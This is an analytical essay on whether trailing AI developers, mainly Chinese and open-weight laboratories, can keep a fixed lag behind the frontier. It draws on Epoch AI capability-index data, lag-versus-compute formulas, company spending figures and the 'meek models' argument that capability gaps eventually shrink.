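# Whether a trailing AI model can stay a fixed distance behind the frontier, and what that costs

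## The frontier, the follower and the ways to measure the distance

Most companies that build large AI models release models that match what the leading laboratory could do some months earlier. For example, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated it slightly above OpenAI's best model from February. A developer that is six months behind today may still be six months behind in two years, or it may have caught up, or it may trail by a year and a half. Where it ends up depends partly on how much it can afford to spend in the meantime, because the leader will keep improving its own models.

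Governments also care about the size of the gap. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's "AI czar", put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts.

The *frontier* is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date. The *leader* is the developer of that model, and a *follower* is a developer whose best model falls below it. The leader changes, though not very often. Of the thirteen models that set a new high in Epoch AI's data between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI built ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one.

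That definition measures a follower's distance from released models, which is shorter than its distance from whatever the leader is already using in-house. For example, the blogger scaling01 (2026) writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute with the methods and data available at the time. *Effective compute is* the product of the two. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a developer that repeats last year's training run with the new methods and the same training compute gets three times the effective compute and a better model. This improves a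 follower's models, but the follower gets no closer to the leader if the leader's methods improve by the same amount.

### Turning many test scores into one

Individual benchmarks (standard test sets, usually scored from 0 to 100%) are a poor way to measure the distance between two models. Strong models soon score near the top of old benchmarks and weak models score near zero on new ones, so the scores don't show how much the models differ. The two models also often have no benchmark in common.

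The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way around this. It is a single capability number for each model, estimated from whichever tests the model has taken, out of 41 benchmarks listed in Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

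expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, moving from 140 to 150 on the capability index raises the expected score from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same move raises it only from 39% to 59%. Raw percentages would therefore make the improvement on ARC-AGI look more than twice as large, even though the gain in capability is the same.

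Estimating all these numbers together links the benchmarks. If model A was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and model B on the medium one and a hard one, the shared benchmark puts both models and all three benchmarks on one scale. The calculation uses only scores. Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability relates to release date or compute, so a steady rise of the frontier over time is a finding about the models rather than a result of the method.

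The index's units are arbitrary, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum, and in theory a ten-point gain is the same improvement anywhere on it. When Epoch AI released the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model succeeds at in half its attempts. At that rate, a model seven points ahead can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long.

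*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method underlying the index, treats capability as a single number for simplicity, while acknowledging that it isn't one. In its fit of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A follower can therefore be close behind in one field and far behind in another, but the index averages out the difference.

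There are two more practical problems. Scores change whenever new results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison and 161.7 in the set Epoch AI used in September, a change of 2.3 points when the gap under study is 7 or 8. Developers can also train towards public tests. Followers that publish their models seem to do this more than leaders do, since *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts them almost twice as far behind on private tests as on public ones.

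### Months, points and compute

People use "the gap" to mean at least three things. The *lag* is the number of months since the frontier was at the level of the follower's current best model. The *capability gap* is the difference, in points, between the leader's and the follower's scores on a given date. The *compute ratio* is the leader's compute divided by the follower's.

Multiplying a follower's lag in years by the frontier's yearly progress gives the capability gap. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and since then the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year. Epoch AI gets this figure by fitting a straight line through every model that was the best in the world on its release. The line for models without this kind of reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points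 a year.

Whether a follower keeps up with the frontier can depend on whether the distance is measured in points or in time. When the frontier gains 14 points a year, a follower 7 points behind has a lag of six months. If the frontier doubles its pace to 28 points a year and the follower stays 7 points behind, the lag falls to three months once the frontier has run at the new pace for that long. At the older rate of 6 points a year, the same gap would have been a lag of fourteen months. A follower that instead keeps its six-month lag through the doubling ends up 14 points behind.

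Published gaps in points and in months do not always match. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) trailed the frontier by 8 points and by four months. At 14 points a year, however, 8 points is nearly seven months. Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch decided that a model had caught up. For each day, its analysts took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent frontier model that was not *significantly* better. To pass this test, the open-weight model only had to come out ahead in 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the analysts had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. A reported lag of "four months" may therefore include a generous allowance for measurement error.

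The compute ratio depends on whether one compares companies, countries or individual models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares company budgets and reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. 80,000 Hours compares whole countries and puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Neither ratio shows how much compute went into any one finished model, because laboratories use most of their compute on experiments.

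None of these ratios translates directly into months, either. DeepSeek, another Chinese start-up, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 3 points below OpenAI's o1 and was about two months behind the frontier's trend line. Its training compute was about a tenth of o1's, according to figures reported by Epoch AI, which are an estimate for R1 and an admitted guess for o1. By contrast, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out a month before GPT-5 and scored 3 points lower, even though it used more than seven times the training compute, according to speculative estimates in Epoch AI's data. Converting a compute ratio into a lag requires assumptions about how fast the leader's effective compute is growing and how well each side uses the compute it has.

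Finally, one can measure the distance backward or forward in time. The lag is the backward measure, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward measure is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which would be its *catch-up time* if the leader stopped advancing. The two figures agree only when the follower retraces the leader's path at a constant delay. Using a preliminary score and fitted trend lines, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about six months behind the American frontier, but projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview only in March 2027, eleven months after its launch. The backward figure is safer to use because the forward figure is a forecast.

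### Why one developer's lag looks like a saw

Between releases, a developer's best model stays the same while the frontier advances, so the lag grows by one month every month. When a new model comes out, the lag drops in a day. The table illustrates this with DeepSeek's record. It compares the date of each release that raised the company's best score with the date when the trend line fitted by Epoch AI passed the same level.

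| DeepSeek release | Date | ECI | Lag the day before (months) | Lag on release (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | – | 2.2 |
| R1 (update) | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 Sep 2025 | 145.0 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.5 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| V4-Pro | 24 Apr 2026 | 149.2 | 11.6 | 9.3 |
| V4 Flash 0731 | 31 Jul 2026 | 154.4 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| V4 Pro 0813 | 13 Aug 2026 | 155.2 | 8.6 | 7.9 |

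On 30 July 2026 DeepSeek was a year behind, and on 31 July it was eight months behind. Both statements are correct, and they describe the same company with the same staff and the same chips. (Small differences between rows mean little, by the way. The 90% interval for V4 Flash 0731 is almost 4 points wide, which is more than three months of frontier progress.)

A trailing developer's lag grows between releases, so a "fixed distance" can only mean a stable average. If a developer releases a model every six months and is four months behind on each release day, its lag ranges from four to ten months and averages seven. If it starts releasing every two months, still four months behind each time, the average falls to five. The release-day figure alone would not show this improvement, and it would make developers that release rarely look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

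The frontier also moves in steps, so there is usually no past model with exactly the follower's score. scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag in that case. One is to count from the nearest frontier model above the follower, which understates the lag. Another is to count from the nearest one below, which overstates it. The third is to fit a smooth line to the frontier and count from that. For Kimi K3, the neighbouring models gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and the fitted lines gave 6.1 months. A fitted line evens out accidents of timing, but it can also hide a real break in the trend.

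The lag rises and falls less when several developers are measured as a group, because at least one of them has usually released a model recently. On that same 30 July, when DeepSeek was more than twelve months behind, Moonshot's two-week-old Kimi K3 was between five and six months behind on the same trend line. A group can therefore keep a steady lag even as its leading member changes and some members fall behind permanently.

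### Who the followers are

Chinese laboratories are the followers people usually have in mind. They include large technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models). Epoch AI compared the two countries and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models about seven months behind on average.

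Most of these companies publish the weights of their best models, so reports on "Chinese AI" and on "open models" often give similar numbers. But the two groups are not the same. Alibaba has offered Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and Mistral, which has released many open-weight models, is French. OpenAI was not trailing when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but that model scored 9 points lower than GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later.

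Another kind of follower is the closed laboratory below the frontier, such as xAI. Meta joined this group in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark as a closed model after years of publishing its Llama models. Such followers are not always short of compute, as Grok 4 shows, whereas Epoch AI estimates that many Chinese and open-weight developers have about a tenth as much as a frontier company.

Companies also move between groups. Baidu turned to open weights after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded, while Alibaba has shown signs of going the other way. If a strong developer stops publishing its weights, the measured lag of open-weight models can grow even though no developer has slowed down. Whether a follower can hold its distance is clearest for a single developer with a single budget, but most available measurements cover groups.

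Partly for these reasons, the same record of releases supports different forecasts. scaling01 extended the trend lines on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a rival to the ECI that leans towards agent and coding tasks, and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. On the ECI, the lines never cross. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sees cycles in which a leader jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others then work out how it was done. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November 2026, argued that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to nine as access to American chips and models tightens.

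Such forecasts reflect three positions. The first is that the lag holds steady, provided that the follower's spending grows as fast as the leader's. The second is that the gap closes even for followers who spend less, because reproducing a result costs less than getting it first. The third is that the gap widens, as leaders extend their advantage in compute, keep more of their work secret and use their own models to build the next ones.

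## The case that the lag holds steady while the follower keeps pace in spending

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho looked at why Chinese models had not fallen far behind on the ECI, even though many of their developers have about a tenth of a frontier company's compute. He "weakly" guessed that the overall compute gap hadn't changed much over time, and that this was why the capability gap hadn't either. On this view, a developer that keeps a tenth of the leader's compute trails by the same distance every year.

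*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by following releases. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, writes that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off claims that open models are closer to the frontier than ever. He finds those claims overblown. He puts the gap at about six months and "holding steady", and thinks a lag of six to nine months is by far the most likely future.

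Lambert is surprised that the gap hasn't grown. He and many others expected it to, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have vastly more compute, purchased data and user data than the developers of open models. He wonders whether the gap has held because performance rises only with the logarithm of compute, and the arithmetic suggests that this is half of the explanation.

### From a compute ratio to a lag

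The leader's effective compute grows for three reasons. Each year the leader spends more on compute (by a factor s), each dollar buys more compute (h), and better methods get more out of each unit of compute (q). The yearly growth of its effective compute is therefore

g = s × h × q

If s = 3.5, h = 1.4 and q = 3, then g = 14.7. These values are illustrative, though the first two are close to published estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, chip performance per dollar 1.49 times, and the training compute of frontier language models 5 times, which is close to the 4.9 given by s × h here. The value of q, which measures algorithmic progress, is much less certain. An older dashboard, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, estimated that algorithmic progress in language models was equivalent to doubling compute every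 5 to 14 months, so q could be from 1.8 to 5.3.

Now suppose that the follower has 1/R of the leader's compute and equally good methods. If the leader's effective compute today is E, the follower's is E/R. The leader's own effective compute L years ago was E/g^L. The lag is the value of L that makes these two equal:

E/g^L = E/R, so g^L = R, and **L = ln R / ln g**

In words, the lag is the time the leader takes to multiply its effective compute by R. For a tenfold deficit that is 2.30 / 2.69 = 0.86 years, or about 10 months. (With q at the ends of Epoch's range, it would be 8.5 or 12.7 months.)

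The lag doesn't depend on E, so it doesn't matter how large the two developers are or what year it is. If R and g stay the same, so does the lag.

The logarithm also explains why a huge advantage in resources gives only a modest lead. Doubling the leader's advantage from tenfold to twentyfold adds three months to the lag. That accounts for part of what surprised Lambert. But the logarithm doesn't explain why the lag would stay the same if the leader's advantage kept growing, because an advantage that doubled every year would add three months to the lag every year.

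### What happens if the follower spends less

To keep R fixed, the follower must increase its compute as fast as the leader does, which here means 4.9 times a year. Suppose instead that the follower's effective compute grows by some smaller factor f. In each calendar year it then covers only ln f / ln g years' worth of the leader's progress, and its lag grows by the remainder:

added lag per year = 1 − ln f / ln g

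The table shows four followers that all start with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| What the follower does | Yearly growth of its effective compute | Lag added each year (months) | Lag after two years (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises spending 3.5 times a year, like the leader | 14.7× | 0 | 10.3 |
| Keeps its budget constant | 1.4 × 3 = 4.2× | 5.6 | 21.5 |
| Keeps its compute constant | 3× | 7.1 | 24.5 |
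| Stops training | 1× | 12 | 34.3 |

A follower with a constant budget does better than one with constant compute, because chips get cheaper and the same money buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. In both cases the follower's models improve, but more slowly than the leader's.

Even a follower that doubles its budget every year, which is very fast growth for almost any company, falls another two and a half months behind the frontier each year.

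### The efficiency that a short lag implies

The formula predicts a lag of about 10 months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. Most measured lags are shorter. Epoch AI put the lag for the best open-weight models in early 2026 at four months. Under the formula, a four-month lag gives R = 14.7^(4/12) = 2.45, so the follower would need about 41% of the leader's compute. If it has only 10%, it must be getting about four times as much out of each unit of compute.

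Call this efficiency advantage e. The formula becomes L = ln(R/e) / ln g. The size of e depends heavily on which lag one starts from:

| Measured lag | Compute needed with equal methods | Efficiency advantage needed with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026) | 50% | 5.0× |
| 4 months (open-weight models, early 2026) | 41% | 4.1× |
| 6 months (Lambert's estimate) | 26% | 2.6× |
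| 7 months (Chinese average since 2023) | 21% | 2.1× |
| 8 months (the four-month lag, doubled) | 17% | 1.7× |

The top row uses the newest reading, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The bottom row allows for a longer lag on private tests, where *How far behind are open models?* found it was almost twice as long. If the same adjustment applies to Epoch AI's four months, most of the efficiency advantage disappears.

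The four-month figure also includes Epoch AI's generous allowance for measurement error, so the 8-point gap over the same months is a useful check. If 14.7 times the effective compute produces the frontier's gain of 14 points a year, then a tenfold difference in effective compute corresponds to 12 points, and an 8-point gap corresponds to a 4.6-fold difference. The efficiency advantage would then be about twofold rather than fourfold.

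But the compute deficit may be larger than tenfold. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need to be 41 times as efficient to stay four months behind, which is hard to believe.

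"About four times" is a central estimate with a wide range around it. It agrees with Ho's separate guess that training on the outputs of stronger models narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times". Whether the lag holds steady depends less on the size of the advantage than on whether it lasts. A constant fourfold advantage makes the lag about six months shorter, and the lag then stays constant. If R grows, the advantage has to grow with it to keep the lag steady.

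### Has the compute gap changed?

Ho's guess is about overall compute budgets, and he says there isn't enough data on those to check it. The data on training compute are better and point to some widening.

Epoch AI compared the largest training runs for language models inside and outside China, using data up to January 2025. Since late 2021, the Chinese runs had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year and the others by 4.8. At those rates, Chinese developers would have needed two years to reach the level the others had already reached, which implies that the largest Chinese runs were about an eighth the size. The gap in size would also grow by two-thirds each year, adding a little over two months to the lag annually under the formula. But a different statistical fit gave growth factors of 3.5 and 4.3, which would add less than a month a year.

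By April 2026, Ho thought the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so". Individual pairs of models fit that description. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 used roughly a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1. A year later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the compute of GPT-5, according to estimates collected by Epoch AI, and scored 2 points lower. The estimates for both OpenAI models are speculative, so the change from a tenth to an eleventh doesn't by itself show that the gap grew.

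Ho also gives three reasons to be careful with such comparisons:

- The best models aren't always the ones that used the most compute. He thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, and guesses the same of Doubao Pro, a Chinese model. A trend through the largest training runs may therefore include models that nobody would call the frontier.
- Training compute is only part of a company's compute, and his argument is mostly about the whole.
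- During this period, developers were scrambling to build reasoning models, which gave a much larger boost in efficiency than most innovations do. When a company made that switch could matter more than how much compute it had.

Even if the compute gap has been widening slowly, the record of releases might not show it. Epoch AI found that the Chinese lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023. With swings that large, it would be very hard to see the lag growing by one or two months a year.

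More recent spending figures are less favourable to followers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. Zhipu AI increased its research and development spending by only 36.6% in the first half of 2026, to 2.1 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. That total presumably includes salaries, so it is an imperfect guide to compute. If Zhipu's compute spending grew at the same rate, its lag would grow by about four months a year under the formula. But Zhipu would not be keeping pace in spending, so its growing lag would not be evidence against the claim that followers who do keep pace hold their distance.

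### Equal access to algorithms

In the basic formula, both developers get the same methods at the same time. In practice, a follower learns of a new method late and then has to train a model with it. Ho points out that even a company that understood a rival's innovations on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

A constant delay of this kind adds a fixed amount to the lag. If the follower's methods are d months old, its lag increases by d × ln q / ln g, or about 0.4 months for each month of delay. A three-month delay adds 1.2 months, and a six-month delay adds 2.5. The lag grows from year to year only if the delay does, for instance because leaders get better at keeping secrets.

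Treating algorithmic efficiency as one number also leaves out the effect of scale. Ho notes that some innovations, such as the transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models), save more compute in larger training runs. A follower using the same methods as the leader then benefits less from them because its runs are smaller. The true lag would be longer than ln R / ln g, and each further increase in scale could favour the leader a little more.

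One comparison, however, suggests that the follower uses compute more efficiently. Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b eleven days later. Epoch AI estimates that the two used almost the same training compute, yet Alibaba's model scored 145.8 and OpenAI's scored 140.8. At 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that gap implies a 2.6-fold efficiency advantage for the follower. This is weak evidence, because the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap and OpenAI may not have used its best methods in a model it was giving away. Still, the result is consistent with the advantage that the backward calculation requires.

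### Whether capability follows effective compute

The lag formula also assumes that equal effective compute produces equal capability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports a relationship of this kind. It plots OpenAI's total research compute from 2018 to 2025 alongside METR's time horizon, and both rise exponentially at nearly the same rate. In the paper's model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. This correlation doesn't establish cause, and the compute figures involve guesswork about which chips OpenAI used and at what price.

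DeepSeek's record in 2025 allows a rough test, because its training compute hardly changed. Epoch AI estimates 4.0 × 10^24 operations for R1 in January and 4.2 × 10^24 for V3.2 in December. Under the illustrative factors, DeepSeek's lag should have grown by about 6 months in that time. On Epoch AI's trend line, it grew by 4.7 months, from 2.2 to 6.9. OpenAI's training compute may have grown more slowly than the illustrative rate in this period (rough estimates for o1 and GPT-5 suggest that it about doubled in a year), in which case the predicted increase is about 4 months. This is only one company over ten months, but its lag grew by about as much as predicted.

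Other comparisons fit badly. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which had come out less than seven months earlier. If the speculative estimate for Grok 4 is correct, it used about 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. Half a year of algorithmic progress at q = 3 would explain less than a twofold difference in compute.

The kind of training matters as well as the amount. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that a unit of compute used for reasoning training improved models far more than a unit used for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The reasoning training for o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-4o. A follower that quickly moves compute into the more productive kind of training can gain on the leader without using more compute overall. It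 can do this only once for each new kind of training, and only until the leader has scaled up that training too.

### Training runs and the rest of the research budget

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses company disclosures and Epoch AI's data on individual models to estimate how much of three companies' research compute spending went into the models they released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The ratio R therefore depends heavily on whether it compares whole research budgets or final training runs.

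| Company | Research compute spending | Share on final training runs | OpenAI's advantage, whole budget | OpenAI's advantage, final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | – | – |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | $216 million | 12.3% | 23× | 18× |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 35× | 15× |

For MiniMax, the formula gives a lag of 16 months with the first ratio and 12 months with the second. OpenAI's figures are for 2024 and the other two companies' periods run into 2025, so the ratios on any single date were probably larger. If every company kept the same share for final runs every year, either ratio could show whether the lag is steady, since both would change at the same rate. Nobody has data over enough years to tell whether the companies' shares stay the same.

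Followers may need fewer experiments because they can see what worked for the leader, but Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers three companies and has wide error margins. MiniMax's higher share seems to fit the idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12%, which they describe as a lower bound, when its Hailuo video models are left out.

Their figures do show that both followers spend most of their research compute on something other than final runs, so "keeping pace in spending" has to refer to the whole research budget. Suppose a follower matches the growth of the leader's training runs but cuts back on experiments, so that its methods improve twofold a year instead of threefold. The ratio of its training-run compute to the leader's stays fixed, but it still falls almost two months further behind every year.

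## The case that the gap closes even for followers who spend less

If the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year, a developer with a constant budget falls almost six months further behind every year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses nearly the same growth factors, yet concludes that such a developer's model ends up almost as good as the leader's. "Meek" models are those trained or run on a small fixed budget. The two results are compatible because the first measures the lag in months and the second measures how much better the leader's model is.

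### Why the difference peaks and then shrinks

Gundlach and colleagues judge a model by its *loss*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that actually follows. Writing C for effective compute, they use a published scaling law, a fitted curve that relates loss to compute:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

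No amount of compute removes the 1.7 term, because text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the other term, the avoidable loss, by 30%, so each increase gains less than the one before.

Suppose that two developers start with the same effective compute, C₀. One keeps its budget constant, so its effective compute grows by h × q a year. The other also multiplies its spending by s each year. After t years, the difference in loss is

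difference = 1070 × [(h × q)^t × C₀]^(−0.155) − 1070 × [(s × h × q)^t × C₀]^(−0.155)

This is the follower's avoidable loss minus the leader's, and the 1.7 cancels out. The paper sets h at 1.4, q at 2.8 and s at about 3.6, and starts both developers on $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations. The table has the same starting point but uses the illustrative factors, so the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year and the leader's by a factor of 14.7.

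| Years | Follower's avoidable loss | Leader's avoidable loss | Difference | Follower's lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.560 | 0.12 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.244 | 0.19 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.279 | 0.106 | 0.17 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.013 | 0.08 | 56 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.01 | 112 |

In the early years the leader's extra compute removes a lot of loss, and the difference grows. Later the leader has little avoidable loss left, while the follower is still cutting its own. The difference is largest after

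ln[ln(s × h × q) / ln(h × q)] / (0.155 × ln s) = 3.2 years

By then the leader has 57 times the follower's compute. A follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute today is in the same position as one that stopped raising its budget 1.8 years ago. If it keeps its budget constant, the difference in loss should grow for another 1.4 years and then start to shrink.

At the peak, the leader's model gives the correct next token a probability about 21% higher than the follower's does (as a geometric average). After 20 years, this advantage has fallen to 1%. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer who can see both models' probabilities would need to pick the better one with 95% confidence. Their formula gives 14 tokens at the peak, 34 after 10 years and about 270 after 20. The models become harder to tell apart, but 270 tokens is still less than a page.

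The timing of the peak is much less certain than the shape of the curve. With an older scaling law, whose exponent is 0.057 instead of 0.155, the difference in loss peaks after about nine years (Gundlach and colleagues put it at ten), when the leader has some 60,000 times the follower's compute. The leader couldn't keep raising its spending for that long. A $1 billion training budget that grew 3.5 times a year would reach $276 trillion in ten years, more than the world economy produces in a year. But in the paper's model, even stopping spending growth after five years hardly changes the difference in loss, because extra spending lowers loss so little by then.

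Loss may also not be the right thing to measure. The formula implies that the disadvantage of a developer who has trained models on $1,000 since 2017 peaked around 2020 and had halved by 2026, when the leader was spending tens of thousands of times as much. Few people would describe the $1,000 model as closing in on the frontier.

Gundlach and colleagues convert loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and find that the leader's advantage still rises and then falls. The advantage lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row. They are less sure that this pattern holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, because these models do more than imitate human text. They also accept that a tiny difference in loss could decide who wins in competitive settings.

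### Cheaper training helps the leader too

Pilz, Heim and Brown described the underlying mechanism two years earlier in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More efficient training makes any given level of performance cheaper to reach, which they call the *access effect*, and improves the performance that any given budget can buy, which they call the *performance effect*.

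Their example of the access effect is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. (Running models has become cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls five to ten times a year.)

To show how the two effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, each spending a constant amount every year. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability, followed by the company and then the individual. If efficiency improves by a factor of 4.2 a year, an actor with a tenth of the large investor's budget reaches the capability 19 months after the investor, and one with a thousandth reaches it almost five years after. By then, the large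 investor has gained other capabilities that nobody else has, through the performance effect.

Cheaper training spreads old capabilities without necessarily closing the gap, but Pilz and colleagues expect smaller actors to catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left even the best-funded developers almost no room to improve. The application can also set the ceiling. A voice-controlled app that only needs to recognise a fixed set of commands is no more useful with a model that understands rarer words.

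The meek-models argument can be read as a claim that predicting text has a ceiling of this kind, at a loss of 1.7. Where there is no ceiling, Pilz and colleagues expect the leader's growing investment and unpublished methods to widen its lead.

### Frontier performance on a gaming card

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published a finding that seems to support convergence. They studied open-weight models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs less than $2,500. They put the limit at about 28 billion parameters for the previous card, the RTX 4090, and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, assuming users compress each parameter to four bits. They fitted one trend line to the best small models and another to the frontier, and measured the average distance between the lines.

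The small models were 6.3 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. On LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the small models were 12.4 months behind. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

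But a cheap card can only run these models. Alibaba, Google and the other developers train them on far larger systems, and Epoch AI names distillation from stronger models as one reason for the models' success. The finding therefore shows that users get near-frontier performance cheaply within about a year, but not that a developer with a small training budget could have produced that performance.

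Gundlach and colleagues model these two cases separately, and users catch up much faster than developers do. They assume that a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year. A model ten times as large is trained with about a hundred times the compute, so the effective compute behind the model this user can afford grows roughly 230-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the frontier. This growth continues until the user can run the best model available.

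Their own data fit this distinction. Commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had rapidly approached the best models at any price. To test the claim about training budgets, they had to use parameter count as a rough stand-in for compute. By that measure the gap seemed constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. The gap on MMLU-Pro was also widest in 2023 and 2024, whereas their formula had predicted a peak around 2027.

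Epoch AI has published newer comparisons of open and closed models, but its list of work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, includes no newer version of the gaming-card study. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, an article on Hugging Face, offers a partial update. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, released in April 2026, takes up about 15 GB when compressed, so it would fit on the same cards. It scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, released two days later with ten times as many parameters, scored 47. Artificial Analysis has revised its index since Epoch AI's study, so these scores can't be used to calculate a new lag, but small models were clearly still improving.

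### Convergence depends on the measure

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether followers catch up depends on how one measures capability. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are co-authors, so the paper partly revises their own argument.

Let P be a measure of performance that rises smoothly with effective compute, or at least never falls. Fogelson and colleagues call P "meek" if

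P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows

for any growth factors b > a > 1 and any starting compute C₀. In the running example, b is 14.7 and a is 4.2. If the difference doesn't go to zero, the measure is "mighty".

Any measure with an upper bound is meek. Both developers' compute keeps growing, so both scores keep rising (or at least don't fall), and neither can pass the bound. Both scores must approach the same maximum, though the leader gets close to it sooner. This applies to every benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, and also to loss, which can't fall below its floor.

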